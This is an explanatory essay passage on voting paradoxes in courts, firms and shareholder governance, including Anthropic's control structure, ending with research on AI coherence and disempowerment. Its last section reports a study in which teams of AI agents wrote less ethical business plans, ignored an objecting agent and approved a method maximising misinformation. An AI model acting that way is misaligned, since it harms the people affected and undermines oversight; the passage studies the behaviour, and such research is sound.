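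The Supreme Court's August 2025 ruling in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* has a similar structure. A lower court had set aside both the cancellation of research grants and the guidance behind the cancellations, and the justices had to decide whether to suspend that decision while the government appealed. Four justices would have suspended both parts of the decision and four would have suspended neither. Amy Coney Barrett would have suspended only the part about the grants, and this became the Court's order. Eight of the nine justices disagreed with part of the order, but the Court's answers were consistent because a majority supported each one and the two were compatible.

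The Marks rule fails in *McDonald* because neither winning opinion is narrower overall. Thomas's opinion is narrower on due process, and the other four justices' opinion is narrower on privileges or immunities. A lower court can still apply the result to another city's handgun ban, but it cannot tell which reasoning to extend to a new question. The legal scholar Ryan Williams has proposed that lower courts follow the decision only when both sets of reasons lead to the same result in the new case. This avoids attributing to the Court an argument that most justices rejected, but leaves some questions open.

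The Supreme Court has conceded that the Marks rule is "more easily stated than applied". In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the justices took at least three positions on how the rule applied to an earlier split decision, and none had a majority. Still, courts seem to find some rule of this kind useful. Stearns found that 13 of the 16 American states that had settled the matter apply the narrowest-grounds rule to their own highest courts, and he cites an English judge who used the same approach in 1942.

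Justices sometimes appear to prevent a majority opinion on purpose. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), four liberal justices agreed with Chief Justice John Roberts that a Louisiana abortion law was invalid, but did not join his narrower opinion. According to Stearns, this preserved a broader 2016 ruling as the Court's precedent. A few weeks earlier, in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the same four had joined Neil Gorsuch's opinion protecting gay and transgender workers, which gave it a majority. Stearns infers the justices' motives from their conduct, but the contrast suggests that a missing majority can reflect strategy as well as disagreement.

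### Precedent and the order of cases

Under precedent, a court that has answered a question is supposed to give the same answer in later cases unless it has a good reason to change it. This works like deciding connected questions in sequence, so the order in which cases arrive can determine the law.

Suppose the nine justices in *Tidewater* had first heard a case that depended only on whether the District is a state, and then one that depended only on the Article I power. They would have rejected the statehood argument by seven votes to two and the Article I argument by six to three. A court that followed both precedents would then have had to strike down the 1940 statute. If the justices had heard the case about the statute first, they would have upheld it by five votes to four. Marshall's old decision was already a precedent against the statehood argument, and the statute survived only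 because Rutledge and Murphy were willing to overrule that decision.

Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, used Arrow's theorem in 1982 to argue that no group of judges with differing views can guarantee the perfect consistency that some critics demand of the Supreme Court. Precedent can stop the Court from cycling among alternatives, but it makes doctrine depend on the order in which cases arrive.

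Suppose the judges rank three legal rules, A, B and C, as Condorcet's committee ranked its sites. The rule considered last will win. If that is C, a majority would still prefer B, but B has already lost, and precedent discourages reviving it.

A court that relies on precedent gains stability by accepting the path dependence that Arrow wanted transitivity to prevent. This may be a reasonable trade-off, since people need to know the law before they sign contracts or build houses. But a stable line of decisions is therefore not good evidence that the judges share stable preferences.

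Nobody fully controls the order in which the Court takes up questions. Litigants decide which cases to bring, and the Congressional Research Service notes that four justices are enough to accept most kinds of case. A minority can therefore put a question on the Court's agenda, although it needs a fifth vote to win. The justices also answer questions that their predecessors left open. Brett Kavanaugh took Kennedy's seat after Kennedy retired, and in 2019 five justices voted to bar the claims of partisan districting that Kennedy had refused to rule out. Replacing a justice in the middle of the Court had changed its direction, as replacing a member in the middle can do in a polarised legislature.

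### Which procedure people prefer

Many people want a court's result both to follow from its reasons and to have majority support. When they cannot have both, experiments suggest that they have no settled preference between voting on the reasons and voting on the result. Bonnefon, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked 1,092 people about seven administrators who had to decide whether an employee fitted a job that required two qualities. Four administrators thought she had the first quality and four thought she had the second, but only two thought she had both. She would get the job if they voted on each quality separately, but not if they voted once on whether she had both.

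| | Share preferring separate votes, if the two qualities often go together | Share preferring separate votes, if they seldom do |
|---|---|---|
| A job nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| A job many people want | 50% | 52% |

People were more willing to vote on the qualities separately when doing so helped the employee. They tended to find the single vote simpler, and those who did were more likely to prefer it.

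Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions of an employee. A majority called him competent and a majority called him motivated, but only two experts called him both. Sixty-one per cent of participants concluded that he was "competent and motivated", which is the result of counting the votes on each trait separately. When the traits were changed to "incompetent" and "unmotivated" and the pattern of votes stayed the same, only 45 per cent accepted the corresponding conclusion.

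A second experiment, with 244 people, used "or" instead of "and", so it had the same structure as *Tidewater*. Most experts denied that the employee was competent and most denied that he was motivated, but five of the seven thought he was at least one of these. Fifty-seven per cent of participants accepted the majority's overall conclusion that he was "competent or motivated". With the negative words, 44 per cent accepted the equivalent conclusion. People therefore leaned towards separate votes in the first experiment and a single vote in the second, in each case the method that gave the employee the kinder result.

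Every participant saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the difference, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely. The participants were also not judges, and they were deciding what was true of the employee rather than what the experts believed as a group. The results therefore do not settle Flanagan's claim that people identify a court's decision with the result most judges voted for. But it is risky to defend either procedure as the one people find natural, since a change of wording changed the majority's answer.

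There is some evidence that discussing the reasons first has other benefits. Bonnefon cites a 1983 study in which juries that settled the facts before considering the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied with their deliberations. In a 1991 experiment by Tatsuya Kameda, people whose own verdict lost were more likely to accept the group's verdict if the group had discussed the elements of the case separately.

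## Firms: how hierarchy and delegated authority avoid the voting paradoxes

Most decisions in a company never come to a vote, because someone has the authority to make them. This can make a company more consistent than a court or a parliament. A chief executive with final authority comes close to being a dictator in Arrow's sense, so if her preferences are transitive, the company's are too.

### Why firms rely on authority

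In *The Limits of Organization*, Arrow (1974) himself defended authority in firms, though mainly because it reduces the communication needed to make decisions. He argued that because members of an organisation know different things and their decisions affect one another, they would all have to learn what the others know to decide well by consensus. If each of 50 managers has one relevant fact, sharing everything takes 2,450 messages, because each manager has to tell 49 others. If they all report to one office, which sends instructions back, 100 messages are enough.

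The person in charge can make mistakes, so she has to answer to someone. But if a second person reviews every decision, the authority has passed to the reviewer. Arrow therefore wanted to balance authority and responsibility. Company boards try to do this by letting the chief executive run the business while keeping the power to dismiss her.

Authority also depends on obedience, and Arrow thought people obey partly because they expect others to. In November 2023 the board of the AI company OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal right to fire him, but few employees expected their colleagues to accept the decision. Fortune (2026) counts OpenAI among only three companies that have ever given people charged with protecting a mission power over investors in a for-profit structure.

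### Two departments with separate powers

A chief executive has too little time and knowledge to decide everything, so she delegates. This can cause problems when two people each have the final say in their own field. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can give even two people the final say over one pair of options each, adopt every unanimous preference, and avoid cycles for all possible combinations of rankings. He was thinking of individual liberty, which requires that people be free to settle some private matters themselves.

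In 1985 the political scientists Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller applied this theorem to organisations, replacing free individuals with departments. Suppose a manufacturer's head of production chooses between long runs of a few models and short runs of many, while the head of sales chooses whether to promise customers normal or rush delivery. The head of production wants long runs to keep production costs down and normal delivery because rush orders disrupt the factory. The head of sales wants rush delivery to win orders and short runs to offer more choice.

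| Production | Delivery | Production head's ranking | Sales head's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs | Normal | 1st | 4th |
| Short runs | Normal | 2nd | 2nd |
| Long runs | Rush | 3rd | 3rd |
| Short runs | Rush | 4th | 1st |

The head of production prefers long runs and the head of sales prefers rush delivery, whatever the other does. The company therefore ends up with both, although the two heads would rather have short runs and normal delivery.

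A company ranking that respected both heads' powers and their unanimous preferences would be circular. Long runs with rush delivery would rank above long runs with normal delivery, because sales decides delivery. Long runs with normal delivery would rank above short runs with normal delivery, because production decides run length. And short runs with normal delivery would rank above long runs with rush delivery, because both heads prefer the former.

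Sometimes the departments can't settle on any outcome, even a bad one. Suppose the managers of a car maker's cheap brand want it to look like the luxury brand, the luxury brand's managers want the two to look different, and each group chooses between the same two styles. Whatever they choose, one group has a reason to change.

The chief executive could impose a solution, but she would need to know a lot about both departments, and delegation was supposed to make that unnecessary. The two heads could also make a deal, which she could enforce. Or she could change what they want by paying both a share of the company's profit.

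Gary Miller argued in *Managerial Dilemmas* (1992) that incentives cannot fully solve such problems. Suppose two managers split the profit equally, and each can do extra work that adds $100,000 to it but costs that manager the equivalent of $60,000. Neither will do it for a $50,000 share, though each would be $40,000 better off if both did. Miller concluded that firms also need leaders who can convince employees that their colleagues will cooperate.

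Sen's theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences cause problems. Departments whose decisions barely affect each other can safely act alone, and managers who work together for years have reasons to compromise that the example leaves out.

### The organisation chart as an agenda

Even a chief executive who makes the final choice depends on which options reach her. Hammond argued in 1986 that an organisation's structure is in effect its agenda, because it determines which options people compare at each level.

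Suppose a chief executive can afford one of four projects. Two deputies each send her one project from their department, and she chooses between the two.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Asian factory | Asian advertising | European factory | European advertising |
| Deputy 1 | European factory | Asian factory | Asian advertising | European advertising |
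| Deputy 2 | European advertising | Asian advertising | European factory | Asian factory |

If deputy 1 runs manufacturing and deputy 2 runs marketing, they send up the European factory and European advertising, and their boss picks the factory, her third choice. If deputy 1 runs Asia and deputy 2 runs Europe, they send up the Asian factory and European advertising, and she picks the Asian factory, her first choice. An outsider comparing the company's decisions before and after the reorganisation might think its goals had changed, although all three people kept the same transitive preferences.

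The deputies could change this by looking ahead. In the company with manufacturing and marketing departments, deputy 2 would do better to send up Asian advertising, which the chief executive prefers to the European factory. Deputy 1, expecting this, would send up the Asian factory. The chief executive would then get her first choice under either structure, but the deputies would need to know her ranking and each other's. She could also ask to see all four projects, but in a large company reading every proposal would bring back the work that Arrow thought authority should save.

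### Owners who all want the same thing

A company can also avoid cycles if the people who control it have the same aim, even if their tastes differ. The two partners whose firm could take 10 on a set date or 14 one period later disagreed because one was more patient. If both can borrow and lend at 10 per cent per period, the 14 is worth about 12.7 on the earlier date, so both should want to wait. The impatient partner can borrow against his share and spend more on the earlier date than his share of the 10 would have allowed. Jackson and Yariv's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that everyone in the group consumes the same stream.

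By similar reasoning, shareholders who differ in patience or in their attitude to risk can all want the company to maximise its market value. This requires that they can trade at market prices, that the company's decision does not change the prices they face elsewhere, and that they care about the company only as a source of money. Steinar Ekern and Robert Wilson showed in 1974 that shareholders can agree even if they cannot insure against every risk, as long as they could already get the plan's pattern of returns from other securities.

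These conditions often fail. A price rise might earn a shareholder $10,000 in profit but cost her $15,000 as a customer. An employee who owns shares may care more about keeping his job than about the firm's profit. A fund that owns two competing airlines may not want either one to start a price war.

Some investors vote without having a stake in the company's success. Hu and Hamermesh (2024), in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, explain that corporate governance rests on the premise that owning shares motivates people to vote for a higher share value. This assumes that people who can vote shares also gain or lose money as their value changes. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry Capital owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug company, Mylan, had offered to buy. Perry acquired nearly 10 per cent of Mylan's shares and hedged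 away the risk of owning them, so it could vote for Mylan to pay a high price for King without losing money if this hurt Mylan.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann found evidence in patterns of company ownership that similar interests among owners matter. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he observed that employees who own their firm usually do much the same work, as partners in a law firm do. Farmers' cooperatives often handle a single crop. Hansmann attributed this to the cost of making decisions among owners who want different things. A common rival explanation is that employees own firms when outsiders would find their work hard to monitor, but this fits law firms poorly, since they record lawyers' work by the hour. The pattern does not show that mixed ownership causes voting cycles, because long arguments and expensive compromises would also put such firms at a disadvantage.

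### Votes for shareholders alone

In 1983 Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel used Arrow's theorem to explain why only shareholders elect directors. They argued that if employees, customers and lenders voted too, their conflicting preferences would produce inconsistent choices, which could destroy the company. Shareholders mostly want the same thing, so they can choose consistently.

Hayden and Bodie (2009), in *Arrow's Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise*, object that this greatly overestimates how often a wider electorate would have circular preferences. Cycles are rare in national elections, which supports their objection, but nobody has collected comparable evidence from companies with a wider electorate.

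Hayden and Bodie also see almost no chance that a cycle among voters would lead to inconsistent corporate decisions. This seems right for elections of directors. Even if voters had circular preferences about candidates, they would still elect a board, and the board and chief executive would then decide what to build and whom to hire. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of most large companies. If the two sides disagree about who should be chair, the shareholders' representatives can choose, and the chair has a casting vote. These companies have survived, but the casting vote preserves some hierarchy.

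Their last objection is that restricting the vote to shareholders may satisfy one of Arrow's conditions only by violating another. For example, a rule that works only because its voters already agree violates unrestricted domain. Easterbrook and Fischel could answer that a company needs a rule that works for its actual owners, not for every imaginable set of owners. Black's committees also avoid cycles because of what their members happen to want.

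That answer depends on shareholders being alike, which Hayden and Bodie deny in *One Share, One Vote and the False Promise of Shareholder Homogeneity*. In *The Argument from Arrow's Theorem* (2021), they add that shareholders with a common aim could still disagree on candidates for the board. Two investors who both want the highest profit can disagree about which candidates would achieve it.

### Shareholders who disagree about social aims

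In *Investor Ideology* (2020), Patrick Bolton and three co-authors tested how alike shareholders are. They placed large investors on a map based on their votes at American companies, as political scientists do with legislators. The main dimension ran from investors who supported social and environmental proposals to those who put financial returns first. A second dimension separated investors who were strict with managers from those who were friendly to them. With two dimensions, Black's result does not rule out cycles among shareholders, though this does not show that one occurred.

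Votes can also conceal what shareholders want. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the oil company's board. It argued that Exxon was hurting investors by neglecting the shift away from fossil fuels. A shareholder who cared only about profit could therefore have voted the same way as one who cared about the climate, though the two would disagree about a cut in emissions that reduced profits.

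Shareholders who dislike a company's aims can sell their shares. Levit and colleagues (2023), in *Trading and Shareholder Democracy*, model what happens when people trade shares before they vote. Suppose a mining company's shareholders will vote on closing a coal mine. If investors expect it to close, people who favor closure may buy shares from people who oppose it, and then vote to close the mine. If investors expect it to stay open, the opposite may happen. Trading therefore makes the company's owners more alike, but the same initial shareholders can end up with either policy, depending on what investors expect. Easier trading can also leave the company with owners whose views are more extreme, which can make shareholders worse off overall.

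### One owner with most of the votes

Disagreement among shareholders matters less if one of them controls the vote. In companies with several classes of shares, founders can sell most of the economic value and still keep control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Elon Musk has about 42 per cent of the rights to cash flow at SpaceX but more than 80 per cent of the votes.

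This makes shareholder votes as consistent as the controlling owner, but it doesn't make the company respond to other shareholders. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised social concerns at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders could not have outvoted him.

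Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Consistent leadership might be one reason, but founders of promising companies can also more easily insist on keeping control.

### Seven founders and one share

Seven co-founders jointly control the AI company Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026. They own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, so any four of them can determine the result, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that their economic stakes are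 roughly equal, so none of them dominates as an owner.

This leaves a committee of seven with a problem that a single controlling owner avoids, which is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the founders are choosing one of three candidates, X, Y and Z, for the board. Three founders rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y by 5 to 2, Y to Z by 5 to 2, and Z to X by 4 to 3. There is no sign that the founders have ever been divided like this, and people who have worked together for years are likely to agree more often than strangers.

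If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. This rule ensures a decision but could affect how the founders bargain. If they expect the public to choose X, the four who prefer Z to X have a reason to unite behind Z. If they expect the public to choose Y, five have a reason to unite behind X. Anthropic says in its filing that Class A shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, but in this example they would, though they would never get the candidate they chose.

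Anthropic also divides authority. The founders' share and the Class A shares elect three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its mission, elects the other four. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, stresses that these are different powers that shouldn't be added up as shares of one vote. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. In principle, the trust and the founders could, like the heads of production and sales, each use their own power in a way that leaves both worse off.

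The three directors whom shareholders elect need only one more vote for a majority, so one of the trust's four seats is especially important. If the trust nominates someone for this "designated" seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a staff vote, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

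Directors may also disagree about how to apply the company's mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its actions affect, and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. They can weigh these aims differently without anyone being mistaken, so a cycle in their votes would not prove that someone had made an error, as it would if they all wanted only the highest profit.

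### Whose goal the company pursues

In *Reconstructing the Corporation*, Hayden and Bodie contrast two common theories of the company. One gives priority to shareholders and often treats them as the company's owners. The other regards a company as a set of contracts among investors, employees and others, with no separate entity behind them. On the second theory, as on Moen's view of groups, a company has no goal of its own.

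As with agenda setters, if a new chief executive or controlling owner would send the company in a different direction, the old direction was probably the predecessor's goal rather than the company's. This seems true of SpaceX, where Musk can outvote everyone else, and of companies with scattered shareholders and a board that rarely resists the chief executive. Hierarchy makes these companies coherent, but their goals come from one person, who may retire or have inconsistent plans.

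A company with many similar investors more plausibly has a goal of its own. Its shareholders may all want it to maximise market value even if some are more patient than others, and the interest rate it uses need not match any shareholder's own. Investors can sell their shares and managers can leave without changing the goal. Such a company is fairly close to what List and Pettit mean by a group agent, but its goal depends on financial markets and on investors who care mainly about money.

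Anthropic is harder to judge. Its public mission could outlast its founders, but four of the seven can now decide most shareholder votes, and the chief executive and other managers make most everyday decisions. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. No single annual election could replace most directors, which should slow any change of direction. If the company still made the same difficult choices after the founders and their first successors had gone, that would be good evidence that the mission was the company's own goal.

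## Whether an inconsistent body can still push the world in one direction

The damage a company or government does depends on its optimization pressure, the degree to which it steers the world towards outcomes of one kind that would otherwise be unlikely. A group can exert a good deal of this pressure even if its preferences are circular and so fail the test of transitivity. Having circular preferences and abandoning plans therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a group wastes much of its power or does less damage.

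### Why inconsistency might make institutions safer

Arbital's comparison of corporations with superintelligent machines gives the reassuring view. Corporations, like the people in them, do not meet the conditions of the coherence theorems. The standard hypothetical danger is a machine that would do anything to make more paperclips. Directors and employees won't do everything possible to ensure that their company survives, and some executives are lazy about responding to competition. People who arranged the murder of a rival company's chief executive would risk prison, while much of the gain would go to others.

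Companies also combine their members' abilities better for some tasks than for others. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could field its best player, but its other employees would hardly improve the moves. But the work of designing an airliner can be divided into parts, so Boeing can design a far better one than any of its engineers could alone. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go, and companies usually plan less cleverly than their smartest employee.

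This is a good reason to doubt that a company would carry out a long secret plan against everyone else. It is less reassuring about harm that needs no clever strategy. Felling a forest or selling cigarettes to millions of people can be divided into smaller tasks, and large organisations do that kind of work well.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked whether more intelligent things are also more coherent. He recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he described partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and nobody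 ranked by both qualities.

The raters judged smarter living creatures to be less coherent, and they judged smarter organisations and AI models the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, presents the survey as support for the view that advanced AI may not pursue one goal consistently.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed sharply about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Some may have rated simpler things as more coherent, since it is easier to describe what a thermostat does than what Google does. The list of organisations could also be misleading. If organisations became famous only by being clever or well coordinated, all the badly coordinated famous ones would be clever, even if the two qualities were unrelated in organisations generally.

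Sohl-Dickstein himself pointed out that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If a growing company's capability rises from 10 to 50 while the coherent fraction falls from 80 to 40 per cent, its effective capability rises from 8 to 20.

The writer Gwern made the stronger objection that an agent can harm others without being more coherent than they are. People kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain, although the raters would probably consider an amoeba more coherent than a person. The United States Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, but its laws still bind the whole country.

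### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement. They had AI models answer the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. A model that always makes the same mistake has only bias. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance.

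Hägele and colleagues tested leading AI models from the summer of 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but this did not fully explain the result, because errors were also less consistent in longer attempts at the same question. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was flat or slightly reversed. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal.

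*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this share reveals little about how dangerous a model is. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 scores almost 100 per cent for incoherence, although its errors are tiny, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores zero. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had studied only whether errors were consistent from one attempt to the next. The revised paper uses a narrower term.

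As a reader of the critique argued, a system skilfully pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, so scattered errors are still some evidence against that kind of failure. But the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues do not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. If it had, they expect bias would come to dominate as models improved. Similarly, if a company pays its managers for profit and ignores pollution, better managers will pollute more reliably when pollution is profitable.

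A committee that averages its members' estimates reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Suppose ten directors estimate how much waste a river can absorb. Because they rely on the same optimistic report, their estimates are 2 tonnes too high on average, with a variance of 12. One director's expected squared error is 4 + 12 = 16, three quarters of it from variance. If the directors' remaining errors are independent, their average has an expected squared error of 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, less than a quarter of it from variance. The board is more accurate than any one director, but it also overestimates the safe amount more consistently.

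### A cycle that always harms the same people

Suppose this board must choose one of three sites on the river for a chemical plant, or build nothing. The three voting directors rank the sites as Condorcet's committee did, and all put building nothing last. A village lies downstream of all three sites.

| Option | Who would prefer another option | Waste reaching the village each year |
|---|---|---|
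| Site A | Directors 2 and 3 prefer C | 9 tonnes |
| Site B | Directors 1 and 3 prefer A | 10 tonnes |
| Site C | Directors 1 and 2 prefer B | 11 tonnes |
| No plant | All three prefer any site | 0 tonnes |

In any series of head-to-head votes, "no plant" loses the first time it comes up, and the village gets between 9 and 11 tonnes of waste a year. The board's preferences among the three sites form a cycle, so no utility function can represent its preferences among the four options. But the cycle affects only which site the board will use. The board consistently prefers building to not building, which matters most to the village. If a plant would otherwise have appeared on this stretch of river only one time in a thousand, the board has raised that chance to a certainty.

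Changing sites could even make things worse. If the company moved once a year and spilled 5 tonnes each time, the village would receive an average of 15 tonnes a year instead of 10. If moving cost more than the plant earned, the company's inconsistency would eventually protect the village, because the company would run out of money. But if the plant earned $12 million a year and each move cost $10 million, the company could keep moving indefinitely.

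The village is better off if the cycle includes an option that spares it. Suppose the three directors are instead choosing between a large plant, a small plant and no plant, and their rankings form a cycle. Whether the village suffers then depends on the order of voting. In Riker's account of the 1956 school-aid bill, the cycle included having no bill, so the House's inconsistency did affect the schools.

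### Other sources of direction

The board in this example pushes in one direction because its members agree on something. When a group is divided, an agenda setter can often lead it to the setter's favourite policy by controlling which proposals come to a vote. Agenda control can also protect the village. If no plant exists yet and nothing can reach a vote without the chair's consent, a chair who cares about the river can refuse to put any site to a vote.

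Cycles may also be confined to a small region, as they usually are when the yolk is small. For example, a legislature might set annual catches for two fishing fleets. The members' ideal points surround 50,000 tonnes for each fleet, and the votes never move the policy more than 4,000 tonnes from that point in any direction. The total catch therefore stays between about 94,000 and 106,000 tonnes. If the fish can replace only 60,000 tonnes a year, every policy in the region will eventually deplete the stock, and people who fish it from a neighbouring country will lose their living.

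Competition can favour one kind of behaviour whatever the directors want. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from companies that treat their waste and grow by 3 per cent a year, and half from companies that dump it and grow by 8 per cent. Even if no board changes its policy, the companies that dump waste will produce 72 per cent of the output after 20 years and 91 per cent after 50.

But this argument requires some consistency, because companies must behave differently from one another for long enough to affect their growth. If every board switched at random between treating and dumping each year, all the companies would grow equally fast on average, and competition would not favor any of them. Habits, equipment and contracts can provide this consistency even if votes do not. Competition also does not always reward harm, because managers may fear personal punishment more than they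 value the company's profits.

### Whether pursuing a goal requires coherence

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that coherence and goals are as closely connected as the money-pump argument suggests. AI Impacts, following the researcher Rohin Shah, explains that any behaviour is consistent with coherence. A utility function can assign 1 to whatever an agent actually does at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else it might have done. The agent then maximises this function perfectly. The same construction works for the laboratory committee that paid $3,000 in fees to get back its original site, and for a robot that only twitches.

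The construction works because it assigns value to whole histories, not just to results. It shows that we cannot infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its coherence in this broad sense. People who expect advanced AI to pursue goals can answer that developers train it to achieve results, which penalises an agent that pays to go round in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues against Shah that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards pursuing goals, even if they do not make it logically necessary.

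Any such pressure is probably weaker in a committee than in a person, because a person can resolve to stop trading, while a majority of the committee would want to repeal such a resolution.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley attacks an earlier step in the argument. In the best-known theorem in this area, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain conditions, including completeness and transitivity. The theorem does not show that an agent violating these conditions will choose something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. The laboratory committee, for example, has incomplete preferences because of its unanimity rule, but the same rule protects it from the dealer.

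A critic replied that, by the same reasoning, there are no voting impossibility theorems, because people can dispute Arrow's assumptions too. Thornley answered that he had used earlier writers' own definition of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem fits it. Thornley's argument is stronger, because Arrow's conclusion does follow from his assumptions, whereas Thornley objects that people have credited theorems with a conclusion they do not contain.

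*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely, proves that it is false in general and considers narrower versions. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth offers a theorem for one limited case, where nothing happens by chance and the agent values only the final situation. Shah's construction doesn't work here, because the agent places no value on the route itself. By this standard, the committee that paid the dealer has failed, since it could have had the same site for free.

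These arguments concern how an agent must choose to avoid harming its own interests. The chemical company's directors can fail that test and still build a plant above the village. To predict that they will build one, we only need to know that they rank every site above building nothing.

### Pressure without a unified agent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any person, institution or AI system planning it. They first observe that economies and states have mostly served people because they depend on them. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers willing to cooperate.

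If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, each institution will have its own reasons to use it. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose out to its competitors, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. People will also invest less in skills they expect machines to take over, which will make the people easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist will lose ground to those who do not. The economy could then drift away from what people want even if every AI system correctly did what its operator asked.

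This argument requires institutions' incentives to point the same way for a long time, but it does not require their preferences to be coherent. Kulveit and colleagues' best historical comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it is weak evidence of how far the mechanism would go, because even oil states have so far needed people to run their police and armies.

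In principle, such a pressure should be easier to correct than a unified agent. A tax on automation would reduce the incentive to automate, whereas a single agent determined to replace human workers would look for a way around the tax. But companies that profit from automation could lobby against the tax, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public opinion. Each company would be defending its own profits, but together they could make the system hard to correct.

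Remedies can also create new dependence. If governments tax AI companies and distribute the money, people regain some income but come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also assume that competition will eventually defeat those who hold back. A law that binds all competitors equally can remove the advantage of giving way first, but a country that passes one may still worry about countries that don't.

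### Organisations of AI agents

Researchers can test a small part of this argument directly by having AI agents work together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Anthropic had trained the main model, Claude Opus 4.1, to follow its published principles, so one might expect several copies to catch one another's lapses.

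The researchers set 12 tasks in which better business results were in tension with ethical behaviour. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business plan for situations based on cases where American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, a software team had to build a program. One program recommended news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as sending a patient home.

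On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Because an AI model had graded the consultancy's plans, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of them without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' plans an average of 0.72 for ethics and the teams' plans 0.38. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals received high ethics scores, but more than three quarters of the gap remained when the researchers left refusals out.

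The agents' work records suggest how this happened. Managers divided each task into narrow parts, and the agents working on a financial forecast or a web search seldom considered the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the method anyway.

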